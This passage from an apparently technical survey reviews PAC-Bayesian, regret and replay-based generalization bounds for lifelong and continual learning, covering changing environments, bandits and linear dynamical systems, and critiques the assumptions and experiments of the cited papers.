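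The formula also requires tasks that did not influence the revision being tested. If results on a validation set influenced a revision, the formula no longer applies to that revision on the same set, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. Wei and colleagues name two existing systems that reuse tasks this way during their search.

### Learning how to get from one task to the next

When the environment keeps changing, there may be no single prior that suits both old and new tasks, but the change may follow a pattern. For example, if the soil gets a little wetter from each region to the next, the team could learn how to correct the previous region's readings and reuse them.

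Pentina and Lampert's other bound covers this case. The system learns a *transfer procedure* *A*, which takes the training sets of the previous task and the current one and returns a posterior $Q_i=A(S_i,S_{i-1})$ for the current task. The hyperprior and hyperposterior are now distributions over such procedures. The environment may depend on everything that has happened so far, but each procedure must have a constant expected loss:

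$$\mathbf E\big[\mathrm{er}_i(A)\,\big|\,\text{tasks }1,\dots,i-2\big]=\mathrm{er}(A)\qquad\text{for }i=2,\dots,n+1.$$

The expectation is over tasks $i-1$ and $i$ and their data. Tasks may change by any amount as long as each procedure's expected loss stays the same from step to step. The condition includes the step to task $n+1$, which nobody has observed, so the team cannot check it. It also excludes one of the paper's examples, a sequence of increasingly difficult tasks, unless each procedure's expected loss stays constant as the difficulty grows.

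Under this condition, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hyperposterior satisfies

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{er}(\mathcal Q)\le\widehat{\mathrm{er}}(\mathcal Q)&+\frac1{\sqrt{n-1}}\Big(KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\frac12+\log\frac2\delta\Big)\\&+\frac1{(n-1)\sqrt m}\Big(KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)+\sum_{i=2}^n\mathbf E_{A\sim\mathcal Q}KL(Q_i\,\|\,P_i)+\log\frac2\delta\Big)+\frac1{8\sqrt m}.\end{aligned}$$

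The *n* tasks give $n-1$ steps, which now take the place of the tasks. The reference $P_i$ may depend on data from before task *i*. If it is the previous task's posterior, the private divergence measures how much the predictor changes from one task to the next.

Successive steps overlap because each one's new task is the old task in the next. The proof therefore separates the even-numbered steps from the odd-numbered ones, so that no task appears twice within a set. The steps in a set can still depend on one another, but the constant-loss condition makes their deviations a *martingale difference sequence*, in which every term has mean zero given everything before it. The proof can then use Hoeffding's lemma to bound the factors of the product one at a time, from last to first, conditioning each on the past.

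With 101 tasks and the other values from the running example unchanged, the bound is 1.26, barely above the 1.22 for 100 independent tasks. So a changing environment adds little to the bound if the change is consistent. The team replaces the assumption of one environment with the assumption of constant loss.

Pentina and Lampert test the idea on points in a plane. Each task is the previous one rotated by 30 degrees. Procedure $A_\alpha$ rotates the previous training set by an angle $\alpha$, adds it to the current one, and trains a linear classifier on both. The system chooses the angle by minimizing the bound. With between 2 and 11 observed tasks of ten examples each, the average test error on the next task was:

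| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| No transfer | 15.0% |
| Learned angle | 14.2% |
| True angle of 30 degrees | 13.5% |

The learned angle achieved about half of the possible gain. As with the 2014 experiments, this result supports using the objective but does not support the guarantee. With 11 tasks and $\delta=0.05$, the constants in the environment term alone come to 1.3. The theorem also applies to a system that draws its rotation angle at random from the hyperposterior, a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one radian (57 degrees), so the angle is often far from the right one. The experiment instead used the mean of that distribution.

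In principle, any method for adapting from one dataset to another could serve as a transfer procedure. Pentina and Lampert caution that such methods usually rely on having a lot of data from the old task, while in lifelong learning every task may have little data.

### Regret against the best fixed representation

It is possible to drop every assumption about where tasks come from, at the price of a different kind of guarantee. Alquier, Mai and Pontil took this route in *Regret Bounds for Lifelong Learning* (2017). Their learner meets tasks one at a time and keeps a distribution $\rho_t$ over representations, such as feature maps. For task *t* it draws a representation *g* from $\rho_t$ and runs an online algorithm on the resulting features, predicting each label before seeing it. Write $L_t(g)$ for the average loss on that task, between 0 and 1. After the task, the learner updates every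 representation's weight:

$$\rho_{t+1}(g)\propto\rho_t(g)\,e^{-\eta L_t(g)}.$$

For every sequence of tasks, even one that an adversary fixed in advance,

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbf E_{g\sim\rho_t}L_t(g)\le\inf_\rho\Big\{\mathbf E_{g\sim\rho}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^nL_t(g)+\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\rho_1)}{\eta n}\Big\}+\frac\eta8.$$

The derivation is close to the PAC-Bayesian one. If the learner never rescales the weights, their total shrinks with every loss. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the remaining total from above after each round, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula bounds the final total from below in terms of any $\rho$. Combining these gives the bound. Markov's inequality is not needed, because only the learner's own draws are random.

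With *M* equally weighted representations and a suitable $\eta$, the learner's average loss exceeds that of the best single representation in hindsight by at most $\sqrt{\log M/2n}$. This bound on the excess, called the *regret*, is about 0.12 for 20 representations and 100 tasks. If the learner is instead compared with the best predictor for each task on that representation, the bound also includes the regret of the online algorithm within tasks, which is typically of order $1/\sqrt m$.

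None of this limits the loss on task 101. After 100 sandy regions, the learner's distribution is almost entirely on the representation that suits sand. If region 101 is clay, the learner's loss there may be 1, but that raises its average over 101 regions by less than 0.01, and the regret bound still holds.

A learner can also have low regret and still perform poorly throughout. If sandy and clay regions alternate, each of the two detectors is wrong half the time, so a learner with an average loss of 0.5 has no regret. A transfer procedure that switches detectors at every step would make no errors.

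If the tasks do come independently from one environment, the regret setting yields a guarantee for future tasks after all. The learner chooses $\rho_t$ before it sees task *t*, so the loss on that task is a fair test of $\rho_t$. By the martingale argument above, the transfer risk averaged over the *n* successive distributions is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\mathbf E_{g\sim\rho_t}L_t(g)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

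For 100 tasks and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is again 0.12. The bound has no divergence term, and the team does not have to hold out any regions, because it tests on each region before training on it. The guarantee applies to a learner that picks one of the 100 distributions at random, including the early ones produced before the learner had learned much, and not to the final distribution.

### Bandits: data that depend on the learner's choices

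In the settings so far, readings within a region were independent, but they are not when the learner decides what to measure. In a *multi-armed bandit* task, the learner chooses one of *K* actions in each of *m* rounds and sees a reward only for the action it chose. Its choices depend on earlier rewards and, through the prior, on earlier tasks, so the datasets from different tasks are dependent even if the tasks themselves are independent.

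In *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits*, Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) prove lower bounds on the expected reward in a new task. To estimate the reward of an action the learner seldom chose, they divide each observed reward by the probability of choosing that action. A reward of 1 from an action with probability 0.05 therefore counts as 20. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely.

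They control the fluctuations in two ways. One is to make the learner choose at random with probability $\epsilon$, which keeps every probability above $\epsilon/K$, and to use a Bernstein inequality for martingales, which takes the variance into account. The other is to clip the weights at $1+\tau$. Clipping can only lower the estimate on average, which is safe for a lower bound on reward, and the martingale version of Hoeffding's lemma then applies. The clipped bound is

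$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal R(\mathcal Q)\ge\widehat{\mathcal R}_\tau(\mathcal Q)&-\Big(\frac1{\lambda_1}+\frac1{n\lambda_2}\Big)KL(\mathcal Q\,\|\,\mathcal P)-\frac1{nm\lambda_2}\mathbf E_{P\sim\mathcal Q}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^mKL(Q_{ij}\,\|\,P)\\&-\frac{\lambda_1}{8n}-\frac{\lambda_2(1+\tau)^2}{8m}-\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{\lambda_1}-\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{n\lambda_2}-c_n,\end{aligned}$$

where $Q_{ij}$ is the posterior for task *i* just before round *j*, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants fixed in advance.

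The new term $c_n$ measures how much the particular data observed so far have shifted the expected reward on later tasks. Nobody can compute it, but Flynn and colleagues expect it to vanish as tasks accumulate. They also assume that expected reward never falls from one task to a later one. This is a one-sided version of the constant-loss condition, and it is plausible for a learner that keeps improving. Even then, $\mathcal R(\mathcal Q)$ averages expected reward over all the histories the learner might have had, rather than conditioning on its actual history.

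In the experiments, tasks had 20 rounds and the learner saw up to 100 tasks. The baseline was a version of ARR that uses the average of earlier posteriors as the next prior. The table gives the average reward after 100 tasks and the best value of the clipped bound, calculated with $c_n=0$:

| Environment | ARR | Clipped bound as objective | Best bound value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions, 2 of them good | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.238 |
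| 20 actions, 4 of them good | 0.720 | 0.796 | below 0 |
| 20 actions, many of them middling | 0.626 | 0.715 | below 0 |
| The same, with a more informative hyperprior | | 0.797 | 0.339 |

A lower bound below 0 is vacuous, because rewards cannot be negative. The Bernstein bound was below 0 in every experiment.

The best rewards and the best bound values came from different settings. The largest $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ gave the best rewards. These values weaken the regularization toward the priors, so the learner adapts quickly. But they also make the terms $\lambda_1/8n$ and $\lambda_2(1+\tau)^2/8m$ subtract at least 0.96 from a reward that cannot exceed 1, so the bound cannot give a useful guarantee.

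### Dynamical systems: one trajectory per task

Time series break independence even when the learner only watches. Huang and Michailidis (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, treat each system as a task. Its state $x_t$, a vector with *d* components, evolves as

$$x_{t+1}=A\,x_t+\text{noise},$$

and the learner must estimate the matrix *A* from one short trajectory. It learns a Gaussian prior over such matrices from other systems, and the posterior for a new system then has a closed form.

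Each prediction error depends on the current state and so on all the earlier noise. Given the past, however, the difference between the expected loss at a step and the loss that occurs has mean zero, so these differences form a martingale difference sequence. For a trajectory of *m* steps and any fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, this gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(Q)\le\widehat L(Q)+\frac{KL(Q\,\|\,P)+\log\frac1\delta}{\lambda m}+\frac{\lambda v}2.$$

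Here $\widehat L$ is the average loss along the trajectory, *L* is the average of the losses expected just before each step, and *v* bounds how much the loss can fluctuate.

The theorem requires a single *v* that works for every possible matrix. But the loss contains a squared error, whose fluctuations grow without limit as the matrix entries grow, and the Gaussian prior allows entries of any size. Strictly, the bound therefore applies only if the prior is restricted to a bounded set of matrices.

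Huang and Michailidis also give a version for a learner that fits the posterior on the start of a trajectory and then predicts the rest. The posterior is already fixed when the rest of the trajectory begins, so it can serve as its own prior. The divergence term is then zero and the bound reduces to an ordinary test on later data, although Huang and Michailidis read that term as showing the value of a good prior. They state that the right-hand side needs those later data, and that they have no bound on how the learned prior improves with more training systems. The paper therefore has no counterpart of the environment term.

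The empirical case for the learned prior is stronger, at least for recovering *A*. On stable synthetic systems with 50-dimensional states and 25 time steps, the learned prior gave a squared error in *A* of 0.21, compared with 0.67 for ridge regression toward the average of the training systems' matrices. Raising the number of training systems from five to 100 cut the error by about 90%. Predictions five steps ahead hardly differed between the two methods.

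For unstable systems, an estimate with a small matrix error can still predict badly, because a slight error in a growing direction multiplies at every step. With ten-dimensional states, regression toward the average had a matrix error of 0.007 and a prediction error of about 22,000. The learned prior had a larger matrix error of 0.14 but a prediction error of 58.

For their experiment on real data, Huang and Michailidis cut brain scans into overlapping windows and treat each window as a system, with 141 for training and 14 for testing. Windows from the same scan share data, so the 141 training tasks are dependent and provide less information than 141 independent ones would. The learned prior had the lowest matrix error, 124.7 against 129.6 for the next best method, but the standard deviation across test windows was about 268.

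### Guarantees for tasks already seen

Guarantees for continual learning also allow the tasks to change over time, but they mostly concern how well the learner performs on the current task and retains earlier ones. A common method, *replay*, stores a few examples from earlier tasks and trains the learner on them together with the current data.

In *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026) analyse replay and related methods for regression. They assume that one true function $f^*$ fits every task and that each input in a new task is a fixed transformation of the corresponding inputs in earlier tasks, such as a rotated image. With suitable weights on the tasks, the error in recovering $f^*$ is inversely proportional to the total number of available examples, so additional tasks reduce it.

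The bounds of Peng and colleagues depend only weakly on the size of the transformation. If one task's inputs are Gaussian and the next task multiplies them by *s*, these bounds grow like $\log s$. Some earlier bounds grow in proportion to a distance between the tasks' distributions, which in this example grows like $s^2$.

The assumption of a shared $f^*$ is strong. It fails in Pentina and Lampert's rotating example, where six rotations of 30 degrees turn the plane halfway round and a point that was positive becomes negative, so no single function fits all the tasks. Peng and colleagues also bound only the average error over the inputs of the tasks seen so far. An accurate $f^*$ should help on a new task with similar inputs, but the bound does not extend to different inputs.

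Wen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds of Replay-based Continual Learning*, bound the average gap between the training loss and the loss over all tasks seen so far. With *b* stored examples and *m* current ones, their basic bound for losses between 0 and 1 is, for a given choice of what to store,

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(W;\text{stored and current data})}{2(b+m)}},$$

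which they then average over random choices of the stored examples. They conclude that storing a single example gives the smallest bound.

The proof of that conclusion wrongly treats the training loss as an unbiased estimate of the average loss over all tasks. With a small store, almost all the weight in the training loss falls on the current task. Suppose a detector, fixed in advance, always fails in the old region and always works in the current one. With one stored reading and 100 current ones, the training loss is about 0.01, while the average loss over the two regions is 0.5. Because the detector contains no information about the data, the formula gives a bound of zero on a gap that is actually about 0.49. The argument does work for a risk that weights each task by its share of the training data, but that risk nearly ignores the old tasks that replay is meant to retain.

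Guarantees about retention weaken as a system revises itself repeatedly, even if no single revision does much harm. Wei and colleagues bound the loss on an old task by the loss when the system learned it, plus an allowance for each later revision. If each of 20 revisions may raise the loss by 0.01, the total allowance is 0.2.

Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Retain or to Adapt?* that a learner which minimizes its average loss over all past tasks implicitly assumes that future tasks will come from the same distribution. The 2014 bound makes that assumption explicitly. If the environment changes permanently, remembering old data can slow the learner down.

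They compare a learner that trains on all tasks so far with one that starts afresh on each new task. Old knowledge gives a head start but can also leave a lasting bias. When it does, the bias outweighs the head start once a task lasts longer than a critical duration. For example, a team that spends a day in each region may gain from old readings that would hurt a team staying for a year. When the researchers made the tasks drift at a controlled rate, a learner trained only on a window of recent tasks did better than either of the other two.
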